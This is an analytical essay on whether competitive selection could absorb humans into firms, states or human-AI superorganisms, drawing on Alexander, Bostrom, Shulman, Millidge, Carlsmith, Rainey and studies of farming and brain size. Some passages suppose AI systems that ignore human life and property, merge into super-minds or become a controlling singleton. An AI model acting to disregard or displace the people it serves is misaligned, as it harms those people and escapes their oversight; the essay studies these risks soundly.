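Suppose that firms of an absorbing type begin with 1% of a market and ordinary firms with 99%. In each round, the absorbing firms grow 2% faster than the others. The ratio between the two groups starts at 1 to 99 and is 1.02 times larger after every round, so the absorbing firms reach half the market when

1.02ⁿ = 99, which gives n = ln 99 / ln 1.02 ≈ 232.

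After 100 rounds they would still have less than 7% and might look like an eccentric minority. They would reach half after about 232 rounds and 99% after another 232. Reaching half would take more than two centuries if a round lasts a year, but only about four and a half years if a round lasts a week. Shulman suggests that an economy of copied minds might double in size every few weeks.

A fairly small penalty reverses the trend. If a tax or fine reduces the absorbing firms' size by 3% in each round, the ratio changes by a factor of 1.02 × 0.97 = 0.9894, so they shrink relative to their rivals. Any penalty above about 1.96% has this effect. But enforcement has to be reliable. If inspectors catch only half of the absorbing firms in each round, the average penalty falls to 1.5%, the factor rises to 1.0047, and the absorbing firms reach half the market in about 980 rounds.

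These figures hold only if the advantage stays at 2% however common the absorbing firms become. If those firms ran short of willing workers, and their advantage fell steadily to zero as their share rose to 30%, their share would level off there. The calculation also leaves out firms that change type. Ordinary firms that copied the absorbing ones would speed the process up, while workers who organised and won better terms would slow it down. Finally, a firm's share of the market can differ from its share of the people, since it may have grown by buying machines.

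### Staying out

People who dislike the absorbing firms and try to live without them may be outcompeted. Alexander's precedent is farming, which in his account spread because farming societies defeated hunter-gatherers, even if farmers lived worse. Bostrom imagines a future in which people have moved their minds into computers and hire outside software for arithmetic, language and even decisions about their private lives. Those who prefer to do their own thinking are like people who knit their own cardigans. They enjoy it, but they are less efficient and lose ground.

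How much the less efficient group loses depends on which of Bostrom's two senses of "outcompeted" applies. In one, the group runs out of resources and dies. In the other, its numbers hold steady while its share of the world's population and wealth shrinks. The second looks much less alarming. A million people who own their land and live as they like do not become parts of a system merely because the economy around them grows a thousandfold.

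Bostrom doubts that they could keep the land. A much stronger group might take it by force, or persuade governments to pass laws in its favour. He also argues that the outcome would be a disaster even if they kept it, because the others would have used up space, matter and sunlight that could have supported far more good lives. The doubt about the land directly defends the third premise, but the wasted resources are a different loss, which a pessimist about absorption need not care about.

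Bostrom's analysis also offers a reason for hope. Intelligent beings can bargain, unlike plants competing for the same soil. In a struggle between more and less efficient types, alliances would probably include both types, so some of the less efficient might join the winning coalition. If advanced minds could commit permanently to an alliance, these members would remain safe. He considers this a risky way to reach safety, with serious drawbacks.

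### Taxes, treaties and world government

Alexander's essay names four things that keep competition from destroying everything: spare resources, physical limits, firms' need to satisfy customers, and coordination. He thinks the first three are fragile. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the list incomplete and the despair premature. He argues that people who believe competitors must sacrifice anything for an advantage are assuming that competition is perfect. In fact, kingdoms do not reliably expand until they collapse, and coffee growers do not keep poisoning their customers.

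Nintil describes how even the society of electric shocks might collapse. Somebody tells the family over dinner that the rules are absurd, and the relatives, who secretly agree, don't punish the speaker. They tell trusted friends, who tell others, until nobody expects the rules to be enforced. According to Nintil, the nearest real cases are religious sects and regimes such as North Korea's, where the leaders control what people know. Armstrong likewise argues that a little coordination can turn some of the nightmare scenarios into much better outcomes.

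Counter-movements such as unions and factory laws impose penalties like the 3% in the example. Bostrom supports the same kind of remedy for his imagined future. He would tax the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidise minds that keep them, so that people could still outsource where the benefit is greatest. He prefers this to preventing harmful types from arising at all, which might require a society without experiment or change.

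But a country that taxes its most productive firms may fall behind one that does not, and the selection then starts again among countries. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control this selection in the long run. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code that enforces itself. Shulman reaches a similar conclusion about copied minds. If their economies double within weeks, one unregulated country could soon dominate the rest. It might also be more willing to go to war. A victory that kills 90% of the population is a catastrophe for a society of people who want to live, but a superorganism can replace its dead with new copies.

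History supports this step less than the imagined futures do. Weber observed in 1909 that the countries with the most exact bureaucracy had not been the most successful. Protecting workers can also pay for itself if they become healthier or more skilled, and a rule that raises output can survive without a world government. Bostrom's conclusion applies to protections that permanently make a country less competitive, and he does not show that most do.

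The remedy also revives the original fear. Shulman thinks superorganisms could make a world order easier to build. Joint teams of copies from countries that distrust each other could inspect each other's territory and regularly return to a saved state, so that neither side could misuse what they had seen. The same techniques could supply identical soldiers, officials and police officers, with perhaps one to watch every resident. Shulman notes that such a government could protect a liberal constitution or create an appalling and permanent tyranny. Alexander's case for monarchy has a related weakness. He suggests that a monarch who has won every contest no longer has to compete, but readers of his essay replied that monarchs must keep generals and officials on their side.

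### An economy without beneficiaries

Even if the premises hold, it is unclear how much people would lose, and Bostrom describes two possibilities. In the milder one, workers remain conscious but have no time for humour, love, games or art, because nonstop drudgery produces slightly more. In the worse one, minds that have outsourced their functions break up into specialised modules, none of which feels anything. The resulting society might be richer and more complex than any before it, but it would contain no one who could benefit.

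Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that play and art would survive because they impress others. Only a healthy peacock can bear the burden of its tail, and witty conversation may similarly show a good mind. But first, much display in nature serves to attract mates, which copied minds don't need. Second, an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would get the same information more efficiently, just as lenders already prefer bank statements to expensive watches. Third, display need not be worth having, as when chiefs among the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their wealth.

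Alexander described a similar loss in an ordinary company in *Ascended Economy?*, on his blog Slate Star Codex (2016). The company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software, and each change raises profits. An automated fund buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. By then the company no longer serves any human purpose, although each decision made business sense.

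Alexander raised the main objections himself. The first companies must sell to people, later ones must sell to those companies, and people own the original shares, so the chain should still serve somebody. He answered that small errors may accumulate. If each of a hundred layers of companies passed on 99% of what the layer below wanted, only about 37% of what people originally wanted would reach the far end. Two companies might also form a closed loop by accident, one making steel to buy mining robots and the other making mining robots to buy steel. Alexander did not know whether a whole economy could work this way. He also doubted that the future would look like his story, because he expected superintelligent AI to arrive before such an economy could develop.

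Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, compares AI systems that ignore human life and property with "Spiegelman's monsters", strands of viral genetic material that the biologist Sol Spiegelman's team bred in test tubes. The tubes contained everything needed for copying, so selection favoured shorter strands, which copied faster, and the virus lost most of its genes. Sotala fears that AI systems without the burden of respecting people would win in the same way. However, the virus could do without those genes only while the experimenters supplied what it needed, and it would have had to keep them in the wild.

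### Competition as the source of human values

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made a broader objection in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. Millidge asked why we should expect competition to destroy human values when it produced them. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced the others. Improving any one ability brings diminishing returns and uses energy that other abilities need, and each new species creates openings for others. As a species spreads, its rivals and parasites also gain more by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and the same process stopped the firms at 30% in the variation on the worked example.

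Millidge uses this history to explain human values. People who cooperate can defeat people who fight among themselves, so competition favoured affection and friendship. He thinks anger and envy evolved because they made people punish members who took advantage of the group. Cultures later turned these drives into ideas such as duty, honour and justice, and into institutions such as liberal democracy, which lets people with different beliefs work together. On this view, the things people value often help social systems compete, so the unstated assumption in Alexander's argument is false.

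But cooperation evolves only under certain conditions. Millidge lists six: roughly equal power, dealings from which both sides can gain, ways to prevent cheating and deception, memory and reputation, good communication, and limited computing power. Limited computing power is needed because people adopt a general rule against stealing when they cannot work out the consequences of every theft. A mind that could calculate exactly when theft would benefit it might never need the rule.

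A simple case shows why repeated dealings and equal power matter. Two traders each gain 3 from an honest deal. If one cheats, he gains 5, but the other never trusts him again, and he gains only 1 from each later deal. If each deal has a one-half chance of leading to another, honesty and cheating both bring him 6 on average. If the chance is higher, honesty brings him more. But if he is so strong that the other can neither refuse nor retaliate, he can take 5 every time, and honesty would bring him less however many deals follow.

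Millidge accepts that AI systems might fail several of the conditions. Some may be far more powerful than others, though he points out that a system stronger than any other may still be weaker than all the others combined. Two systems with single, opposed goals would have little to trade. Systems that could read one another's internal states might be unable to cheat, which would make many human values unnecessary even if the systems cooperated well.

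AIs might also merge. Millidge argues that empires have stayed limited in size largely because rulers have to rely on others. A pharaoh must send generals, who may want to be pharaoh, and officials, who may keep the taxes. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. He compares the "super-minds" that might result to multicellular animals. They could contain extremely specialised members, like the liver cells in a body, and would need defences against members that reproduced for their own benefit, as a body does against cancer. They might also be looser, like slime moulds, whose cells gather to reproduce and then separate.

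Millidge hopes that a super-mind would have to offer values attractive enough for others to join. He suggests that people might join too, through implants that exchange thoughts directly with machines, and so avoid being left out. But anyone who joined might lose any separate point of view, which is the fourth and most complete degree of absorption. His view is therefore a better answer to the fear that competition destroys all value than to the fear of absorption.

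Readers of the talk objected that cooperation among machines need not include people. One pointed out that companies already have reputations and make agreements, but a world containing only companies would be dead. Another distinguished friendship that people value for itself from friendly behaviour that serves some other goal. A strategic machine could drop the second kind as soon as it stopped being useful. A third pointed to what humans, who cooperate well among themselves, have done to other species. In reply, someone, apparently Millidge, conceded that cooperation may be a common outcome without involving humans or matching what people now consider good, and maintained only that competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution.

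### Good values that copy the winners

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less hopeful about competition than Millidge, but he also finds a gap in the pessimists' argument. In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, he separates labour from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a guard for their children don't need to be good at fighting, because the guard's labour serves their values. Carlsmith expects human labour to become uncompetitive once AI is advanced enough, but human values could remain competitive if machines served those values.

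Such machines could also copy the strategies of ruthless rivals, an idea that AI researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption. Someone who wants to fill the world with poetry can gather resources just as a paperclip maker does, and write poems only at the end. If this always worked, even the fiercest competition would not favour the paperclip maker. But it can fail if winning requires methods that good people object to, such as lying or exploitation, or if good people must spend resources protecting the vulnerable.

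Carlsmith's most worrying case is a "locust", a being that values growth for its own sake. It might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which even an AI that wanted only paperclips would consider a waste. Coordination could save Alexander's rats because they would all be better off with an agreement, but locusts want what they are doing and have no reason to agree to stop. Carlsmith criticises Alexander's essay for not separating these two problems clearly enough. He is optimistic that coordination can solve many problems like the rats', but thinks the best futures would also require people to restrict competition from beings like locusts, and he finds the control this would require frightening.

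He is unsure how bleak a world of locusts would be. They would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, and consciousness may come with that kind of intelligence. He also doesn't think there is one scale of competitiveness, because the winner depends on the environment. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. This gives some support to Millidge's belief that diversity will last, but it doesn't support the hope that humans would be part of it.

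### Hanson's worry that selection is too weak

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has almost the opposite fear. He argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and these to a single culture of the world's elite. Health, wealth and peace have made it rare for a culture to die, yet activists keep changing cultures for reasons that have little to do with whether the changes help those cultures survive. As a result, selection has become much weaker compared with the changes that arise within a culture, a condition Hanson calls cultural drift.

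According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, Hanson thinks selection between species matters more than selection within them, and that the same holds for cultures. When there are many small cultures, a harmful custom ruins one and the rest survive, but when there is only one culture, everyone shares the mistake. The main selection left is then through differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have much effect. In an interview with Nothing Human, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he called cultural evolution humanity's superpower and said that "we broke it".

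If Hanson is right, the first premise is weak for whole cultures, even if firms still compete fiercely. His history is also a problem for Millidge's argument, because the number of human cultures fell where frequency-dependent selection should have preserved variety. But Hanson and Millidge agree about what happens when competition relaxes. Millidge argues that creatures with resources to spare tend to drift into strange habits that they don't value, since most departures from a good design are bad. In Alexander's example, by contrast, the rats made art while food was plentiful.

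Hanson has become somewhat more optimistic about solving the problem if human-level AI or copied minds arrive before civilisation declines. A reader of his blog doubted that "drift" was the right word, because the changes seem to have a direction. The reader thought they looked more like selection at several levels, in which individuals or small groups gain at the expense of their culture. That view suggests three remedies: policing from above, enforcement among equals, and harsher competition between groups. The third would bring back the pressure that Alexander fears.

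## Whether humans are becoming parts of a superorganism

Policing, mutual enforcement and competition between groups have also helped turn independent organisms into parts of larger ones. Biologists call this a major evolutionary transition in individuality. In past transitions, genes joined to form chromosomes, two kinds of microbe merged into the first complex cell, cells formed animals, and some insects formed superorganisms, colonies so integrated that each behaves as one organism. If people are going through a similar change, absorption would be harder to reverse than any law or custom, because natural selection would gradually adapt people to their roles in the group.

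### From cells to animals

The ancestors of animals were single cells that fed, moved and divided on their own. In some of these species, the daughter cells stayed attached after dividing. A group that grows from one cell consists of near-identical copies, so a cell that helps its neighbours reproduce also passes on its own genes. Most cells in such groups eventually stopped reproducing and specialised in other work, such as digestion, while eggs and sperm produced the next generation. Bodies also evolved defences against cancer, and by then a specialised cell, such as a liver cell, could no longer live independently.

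It is hard to explain how groups began to reproduce before selection had given them any means of doing so. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, answers with the example of a pond full of reeds. Bacteria need the oxygen at the surface, and they can stay there only by clinging to a reed, where one cell grows into a floating mat. When a mat becomes too heavy it sinks, and cells from another mat settle on the empty reed. The new mat resembles the one its founder came from, so mats vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, although no cell has evolved to make this happen. Cells that spend energy on glue grow slowly and may do badly within a mat, but their mats last longer and found more new ones. In time the mats can evolve their own life cycle and stop needing the reeds. Rainey calls this kind of temporary outside support "ecological scaffolding".

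### An ant colony and a nation compared

Biologists decide whether a group has become an individual by asking whether selection acts on the group as a whole, whether the group suppresses conflict among its members, and whether the members divide the labour and can no longer live alone. In the strongest cases, only some members reproduce. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* quotes the entomologist William Morton Wheeler, who thought an ant colony met this standard and compared the queen to an egg and the worker castes to the tissues of a body.

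The table gives a leafcutter ant colony and a modern nation a rough score on each criterion, where 2 means clearly met, 1 partly met and 0 not met at all.

| Criterion | Leafcutter colony | Modern nation |
|---|---|---|
| Selection acts on the group | 2: colonies produce new colonies that resemble them | 1: nations conquer and imitate one another, but seldom have offspring |
| The group suppresses conflict | 2: workers hardly ever compete with the queen to breed | 1: courts and police limit conflict, but crime and civil war still occur |
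| Members divide the labour | 2: workers of different sizes do different tasks | 2: there are thousands of occupations, though people can change them |
| Members divide reproduction | 2: the queen lays the eggs | 0: people in every occupation have children |
| Members cannot live alone | 2: a lone worker soon dies | 1: most people need the work of strangers, but can find it in another country |

The colony scores 10 and the nation 5, but the criteria are not equally important, and the scores overstate how close the nation is to being a superorganism. An ant worker can pass on her genes only by helping the queen, so whatever is good for the colony is good for her line, whereas a citizen can have a large family while the country declines. Without a division of reproduction, natural selection continues to favor people who serve their own families and is unlikely to adapt them to serve the nation.

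### The case that people are part-way there

The idea that society is an organism is much older than the theory of transitions. *Human societal development* traces it to the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer and notes that since the mid-1990s some scientists have suggested that humans may be undergoing a transition in individuality.

*The economic origins of ultrasociality*, by the economists John Gowdy and Lisi Krall, made an influential case that human societies resemble those of insects. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published it in 2016 with replies from other researchers. Ultrasociality means large-scale society with full-time division of labour and joint food production. In an extract that Bownds (2015) quoted in his blog post *Economic origins of ultrasociality*, Gowdy and Krall trace human ultrasociality to the spread of farming some 10,000 years ago and compare it with that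 of ants and termites that also produce their own food. They argue that farming rewarded groups that managed their crops closely, divided labour finely and grew large. Such groups outgrew the rest, while their members lost autonomy and, in many places, health. This argument offers a mechanism for the precedent Alexander cites, in which farmers displaced hunter-gatherers.

Several of the replies accepted the likeness but disputed the cause. Sheskin, Lambert and Baumard (2016) argued that a large society is a better market for cooperation because each person has more partners to choose from. They added that many of the harms Gowdy and Krall describe, such as patriarchy, make lives worse without reducing the number of descendants. Krasnow (2016), in *Ultrasociality without group selection*, argued that much of human social psychology is older than farming and evolved because it benefited individuals.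 Stith and Vigil (2016) also favoured an explanation in which individuals pursue their own best strategies. If these critics are right, people joined large societies because doing so helped them to reproduce, and selection never had to favour the group over the individual. A farming society would then be very different from a body, though life in it could still be unpleasant.

Other replies were about what people can do next. Farley (2016), in *The continuing evolution of ultrasocial economic organization*, largely agreed with Gowdy and Krall and added money and fossil fuels to their account. He described the resulting threats to civilisation as prisoner's dilemmas, in which each party gains by not cooperating although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Ristau (2016), in *The day of reckoning*, pointed out that people in the lower ranks, unlike insects, can unite and rebel, citing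 Occupy and the American campaign for a $15 minimum wage.

Krall (2023) has since gone further, arguing in *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution* that growing grain created an "economic superorganism" whose basic structure has lasted for 10,000 years and whose expansion now threatens the climate and other species. In *Economics for the future* (2020), Nate Hagens similarly described the world economy as a mindless, energy-hungry superorganism. He argued that it results from people coordinating in firms and nations to maximise financial surplus, which depends on energy, mostly from carbon. Gregory Stock had described a planetary organism much more hopefully in *Metaman* (1993).

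Hagens's superorganism, the world economy, fits the description of a machine-like social system well, because it can ruin the climate even though hardly anyone wants that. The biological comparison is weaker. There is only one world economy, and it has no rivals or offspring, so natural selection can't have shaped it as a whole. Selection could have shaped the firms and states inside it, but then those firms and states would be the superorganisms, if there are any.

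Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine argue in *Long-term gene-culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (2021) that culture now does much of the adapting that genes used to do, and does it faster. Caesarean sections, for example, save women whose pelvises are too narrow for a safe birth, which weakens the selection for wider ones. Because hospitals, schools and legal systems belong to organised groups, Waring and Wood infer that human evolution is shifting from individuals and their genes to groups and their culture. They developed this view in *Cultural inheritance is driving a transition in human evolution* (2025).

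The first half of their argument is stronger than the second. What people inherit through culture clearly affects how long they live and how many children they have. But culture spreads between groups as well as from one generation to the next. A surgeon in Lagos can learn a technique from a video made in Seoul without either country growing, splitting or disappearing. A shift from genes to culture therefore need not turn groups into individuals.

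Some biologists think the transition began but never finished. ProSocial World's *truth and reconciliation for group selection 17 the crude human superorganism* argues that human evolution has the hallmarks of a major transition, because it happened only once among primates and let our ancestors spread across the planet. But competition within groups continues, and human societies only suppress it. Stearns (2007) asked in the title of an article whether we are stalled part way through a transition from individual to group. A stall would suit the optimist better than slow progress, because people could remain between individual and group indefinitely.

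### Whether human brains shrank as societies grew

Parts of a larger organism often become simpler, as human red blood cells did when they lost their nuclei. If people were becoming parts of a superorganism, their bodies might become simpler too, which gives some importance to a dispute over the size of human brains.

DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, collected 985 published skull capacities covering ten million years. Of these, 699 came from modern humans of the Holocene, the period since the last Ice Age. They fitted a line to the logarithm of skull capacity over time and let it bend wherever that improved the fit. The best model, which left out four skulls from two small-brained species, bent upwards 2.1 million years ago, became less steep about 1.5 million years ago, and turned down 3,000 years ago, give or take a thousand.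 The final slope implies a loss of nearly 4% per thousand years, or about 11% since the decline began.

They rejected several older explanations because the date was so late. Human bodies had started to shrink tens of thousands of years earlier, farming was already old, and the supposed self-domestication of humans, in which groups removed their most aggressive members, was older still. They suggested instead that people had come to store knowledge in writing and in other people's memories, and to make decisions in groups. Since brain tissue uses a lot of energy, selection could then favour smaller brains. Their model was ants. Among certain fungus-growing species, those with larger colonies have smaller brains.

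Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected to the sample. Complex societies arose at different times in different places, but the data pooled skulls from all over the world. Only 23 skulls dated from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, the period that mattered most, while 578, more than half the total, were in a single category dated to 100 years ago. Of those 578, 165 came from Australian hunter-gatherers, who had never lived in the kind of society that supposedly shrank the brain.

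Villmoare and Grabowski then reanalysed the data. They kept only modern humans, replaced the individual skulls with an average for each century, and looked for change-points over the last 300,000 years and over the last 30,000. They found none near 3,000 years ago. The p-values for any change-point were 0.74 and 0.26, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also ran a significance test that the 2021 team had not reported, using the original ten-million-year data, and again found no recent change-point (p = 0.62). They concluded that human brain size had been "remarkably stable" for 300,000 years.

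Their tests don't establish that conclusion, because failing to detect a change in sparse data doesn't show that there was none. In *Human brains have shrunk*, DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023) replied that averaging by century gives one skull from a poorly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. They removed a disputed collection of skulls, added others, and compared averages directly. The 136 skulls from before the Holocene averaged 1,458 cubic centimetres, compared with about 1,304 for recent people. They also cited nearly ninety years of research finding a decline, including a study of more than 14,000 skulls.

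This is good evidence that brains shrank but weaker evidence of when they shrank. The reply reports a large difference between skulls from before and after 3,000 years ago, but a steady decline since the Ice Age would also produce a large difference. The complaint about averaging also doesn't apply to the failed test on the original data, because that test used the individual skulls.

De Caro (2024), in a commentary on the reply, found another problem. A group of 25 skulls from Afalou in Algeria, about 11,500 years old, seemed to contain some 20 men and only five women, and men have larger skulls on average. Without this group, the average cranial capacity for the period from 11,700 to 5,000 years ago fell from 1,481 to 1,446 cubic centimetres. But De Caro inferred the sexes from skull size, so he could have mistaken women for men if the population had unusually large heads.

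De Caro still found a decline in the last few thousand years, but thought it continued a trend as old as the species. His line through the averages drops about 50 cubic centimetres each time the age falls by a factor of ten. It therefore drops as much between 10,000 and 1,000 years ago as between 100,000 and 10,000 years ago, in a tenth of the time. The yearly loss grows greatly towards the present, although he calls the decline gradual. When he fitted a similar line to individual skulls instead of averages, time explained only about 5% of the variation.

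Even a firm date for the shrinkage would not confirm the explanation from ants. DeSilva and his colleagues note that brains also shrank among hunter-gatherers who never took up farming, and that in some ants, larger colonies go with larger brains. *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* likewise describes the evidence on colony size as equivocal. A smaller brain is also not necessarily less capable. The 2021 team knew of no evidence that human intelligence had declined, and suggested that brains might have become more efficient. Human brains have probably become smaller since the Ice Age, but nobody has established why.

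### What humans and AI would need to form one individual

Ant colonies and animal bodies formed from members of the same species, but the complex cell formed when two very different microbes merged. Rainey thinks humans are much more likely to go through a transition like the merger, with AI as the partner. For natural selection to act on human-AI pairs, the pairs would have to differ from one another, the differences would have to affect how many children people have, and those children would have to inherit the pairing. Parents already pass on their genes, but a way to pass on the AI is still missing.

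He suggests that a law could require everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy its contents to a device for each child. Families whose devices helped them survive and reproduce would leave more descendants, who would inherit copies of those devices' contents. The law would serve the same function as the reeds in the pond, and people might eventually depend on their devices so much that nobody would need to enforce it.

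Rainey reports a laboratory experiment that illustrates the power of such outside rules. His colleagues put equal numbers of red and green bacteria into 60 small wells, so that each mixture looked yellow. Every two days they chose 30 wells and used two samples from each to start the next 60. When they chose at random for 35 rounds, the faster-growing green cells took over every well. When they chose the yellowest wells, both colours survived, because selection between the mixtures overcame selection between the cells.

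The human version would be much slower and messier. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in ten weeks, while 35 human generations would take most of a thousand years. AI models go out of date within months, and if a company sends every customer the same update, different families' devices will no longer differ and selection will have no variation to act on. A law would have to protect inherited differences from suppliers' updates as well as from parents' forgetfulness.

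Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg described a looser arrangement in a 2025 article in *PNAS*. Its opening paragraphs, reproduced in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), describe a hypothetical AI spread through society that does not reproduce but advises people, learns from them and shapes them in turn. Humans might supply reproduction and energy in such a system while AI served as its information hub, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). The early signs Rainey and Hochberg list include AI's influence on the choice of partners and people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

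By Rainey's later standard, this is not yet a new individual. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) distinguishes three cases. In the first, an AI that persists without reproducing can change which people have children, but the combination of human and AI has no offspring. In the second, AI systems reproduce by themselves and could become partners with humans, as the two microbes did with each other. In the third, which is the clearest candidate for a new individual, children reliably inherit an AI from their parents. Present systems such as large language models broadly belong to the first case.

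Rainey also applies the idea to companies. Firms compete and vary, but do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. If a firm stored its routines, training and decisions in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new site, where it would recruit new staff and run a similar firm. A fast-food chain already does something like this with its manual, but each restaurant gets the manual from head office, so a change made at one branch does not pass to "daughter" branches. A copied AI system could carry such changes to the new site. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply.

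In this scenario, the firms would evolve without any change in human genes, because they would hire suitable people rather than breed them, and each new generation of staff would come from ordinary families. This makes the scenario a better model of absorption than the inherited device, and it could happen much sooner.

When the two microbes merged, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees humans the controlling role merely because they made the AI. Hochberg is less alarmed. He told the Max Planck Institute that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier transitions also cost the parts their autonomy and produced more complex and stable organisms. That is little reassurance for humans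 unless they share in the benefits. The new individual would not necessarily have a mind, either. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) treats that as a further question, which depends on how the combination is organised.

### Individual families, changing groups and several loyalties

The most serious objection to calling a society an organism is that people still reproduce as individuals. Rainey, who takes the human-AI case seriously, thinks a transition to human colonies is wildly improbable. Societies don't produce offspring societies as beehives do. One society may expand and replace another, but he compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain, which changes the forests' inhabitants without producing new forests.

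Rainey argues that to change this, a government would have to assign everyone to a group, forbid marriage and migration between groups, split successful groups in two, and dissolve failed ones. Even then, the new groups might not resemble the old ones, because each would contain a mixture of unrelated people. People would also benefit from breaking rules that reduced the number of children they had, so the government could never stop enforcing those rules. The arrangement could sustain itself only if there were a human equivalent of a queen bee and everyone else were sterile, a prospect Rainey calls "truly horrific".

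Unlike cells in a body, people also change groups. Workers resign, converts leave churches and migrants take new citizenships. When members move freely, the differences between groups fade and selection between groups weakens. The biologist Daniel McShea adds, in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* (2023), that human specialisation is mostly behavioural and mostly reversible. A soldier can become a baker, but leafcutter ant workers are specialised by body size, which they cannot change.

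The biological objections don't rule out absorption as a social process. An army can take over a conscript's conduct even if he has children of his own and later emigrates. The objections do show that natural selection is not fitting people to be soldiers, so the next generation will dislike army life as much as he does. The argument from competition still stands, but without the suggestion that evolution will make absorption permanent.

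McShea's other main objection is that human groups overlap. A nurse may be a citizen of one country and work in another, belong to an international church and a local union, and send money to relatives in a third country. It is unclear which of these groups would be the organism and which would be its rivals. Belonging to several groups also protects her, because the union can help her against the hospital and her relatives can take her in if she loses the job. That protection is weaker in a company town, where one employer owns the houses, the shop and the clinic, so a worker who loses the job also loses access to them.

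## What farms, factories and modern states did to human lives

A farm, a mill or an army can wear people out without changing their genes. Archaeologists and historians have measured some of the effects on bodies, wages and free time when farming spread, when factories replaced workshops, and when governments began to count, school and conscript whole populations. Pessimists usually point to the early harm and optimists to the later gains, so they disagree partly about how large these effects were and when they came, and partly about why conditions improved.

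### Farming and the first states

Adult height depends partly on diet and illness in childhood, so archaeologists use leg bone length as a rough measure of childhood health. On the traditional account, farming made people shorter because they ate fewer kinds of food and lived in crowded villages. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found falling height in 14 analyses from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas, though it also mentions places where height stayed level or rose. *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* reports a large fall in South Asia, where bone length dropped by 1.2 standard deviations when people took up farming, or about 3.6 cm for a man's thigh bone, and height kept declining gradually until the 20th century. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition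 to Farming*, studied 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found stunted growth among early farmers, followed by a recovery that took 6,000 years.

A larger study weakens the case that farming made people shorter. *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) compared 3,507 skeletons from seven regions. In most regions, people had been getting shorter since the last Ice Age, long before they farmed. Men in the Levant, where farming began earliest, became shorter between about 20,000 and 9,000 years ago, then stayed about the same height for 6,000 years. Height was also stable in China. In Central and Northern Europe, it rose after farmers arrived, at about the time a gene for digesting milk in adulthood spread.

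Genes complicate the comparison, because many of Europe's first farmers were migrants whose ancestors had been shorter. Marciniak and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, used ancient DNA to predict the heights of 167 Europeans and compared the predictions with their bones. Relative to these predictions, early farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than earlier hunter-gatherers. After an adjustment for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 cm and was no longer statistically significant. Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence on the stature*, studied 659 people and found that farmers were only modestly shorter, partly for genetic reasons. Farming probably stunted growth in several regions, but the evidence no longer supports a general collapse.

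A shorter skeleton also doesn't always mean a worse diet. Uzoigwe (2026), in *D-termining factors influencing phenotypic evolution in prehistoric Europe*, suggests that European farmers lacked vitamin D because their food no longer supplied it and winter sunlight was too weak to make up the difference. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* offers another explanation for the central Mediterranean, where population grew while bodies shrank. It proposes that energy once used for growth went into having more children. If so, farming could spread even though it left many individuals worse off, which fits Scott Alexander's account.

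Disease seems to have followed much later. *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia* describes a search for microbial DNA in the remains of 1,313 people from the past 37,000 years. Infections that people catch from animals appeared only about 6,500 years ago and peaked about 5,000 years ago, when herding was widespread. The decay of older DNA is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because most other groups of microbes turned up throughout the period.

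The American political scientist James C. Scott blamed states more than farming. In *Against the Grain* (2017), he pointed out that people in Mesopotamia had grown crops and lived in villages for some 4,000 years before the first states appeared. He argued that those states needed grain. Other crops can yield more calories for the same land or labour, but grain is easier to store, tax and distribute, according to the Australian Book Review's account of the book. A tax collector can see when wheat is ripe and come for it, whereas a family can leave cassava hidden in the ground. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) treats the book as a prequel to Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, which criticised schemes that made people easier to govern without making them better off.

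Early rulers also needed workers, and Scott thought they had to capture many of them and hold them in bondage. Scribes at Uruk, in what is now southern Iraq, used the same age and sex categories for captive labourers as for the state's herds. Science News' *The rise of agricultural states came at a big cost* adds that epidemics, drought and resistance to taxes and conscription made these states fragile. In Scott's account, people often left when they could, so a state's collapse may have been a relief to the people who had grown its food.

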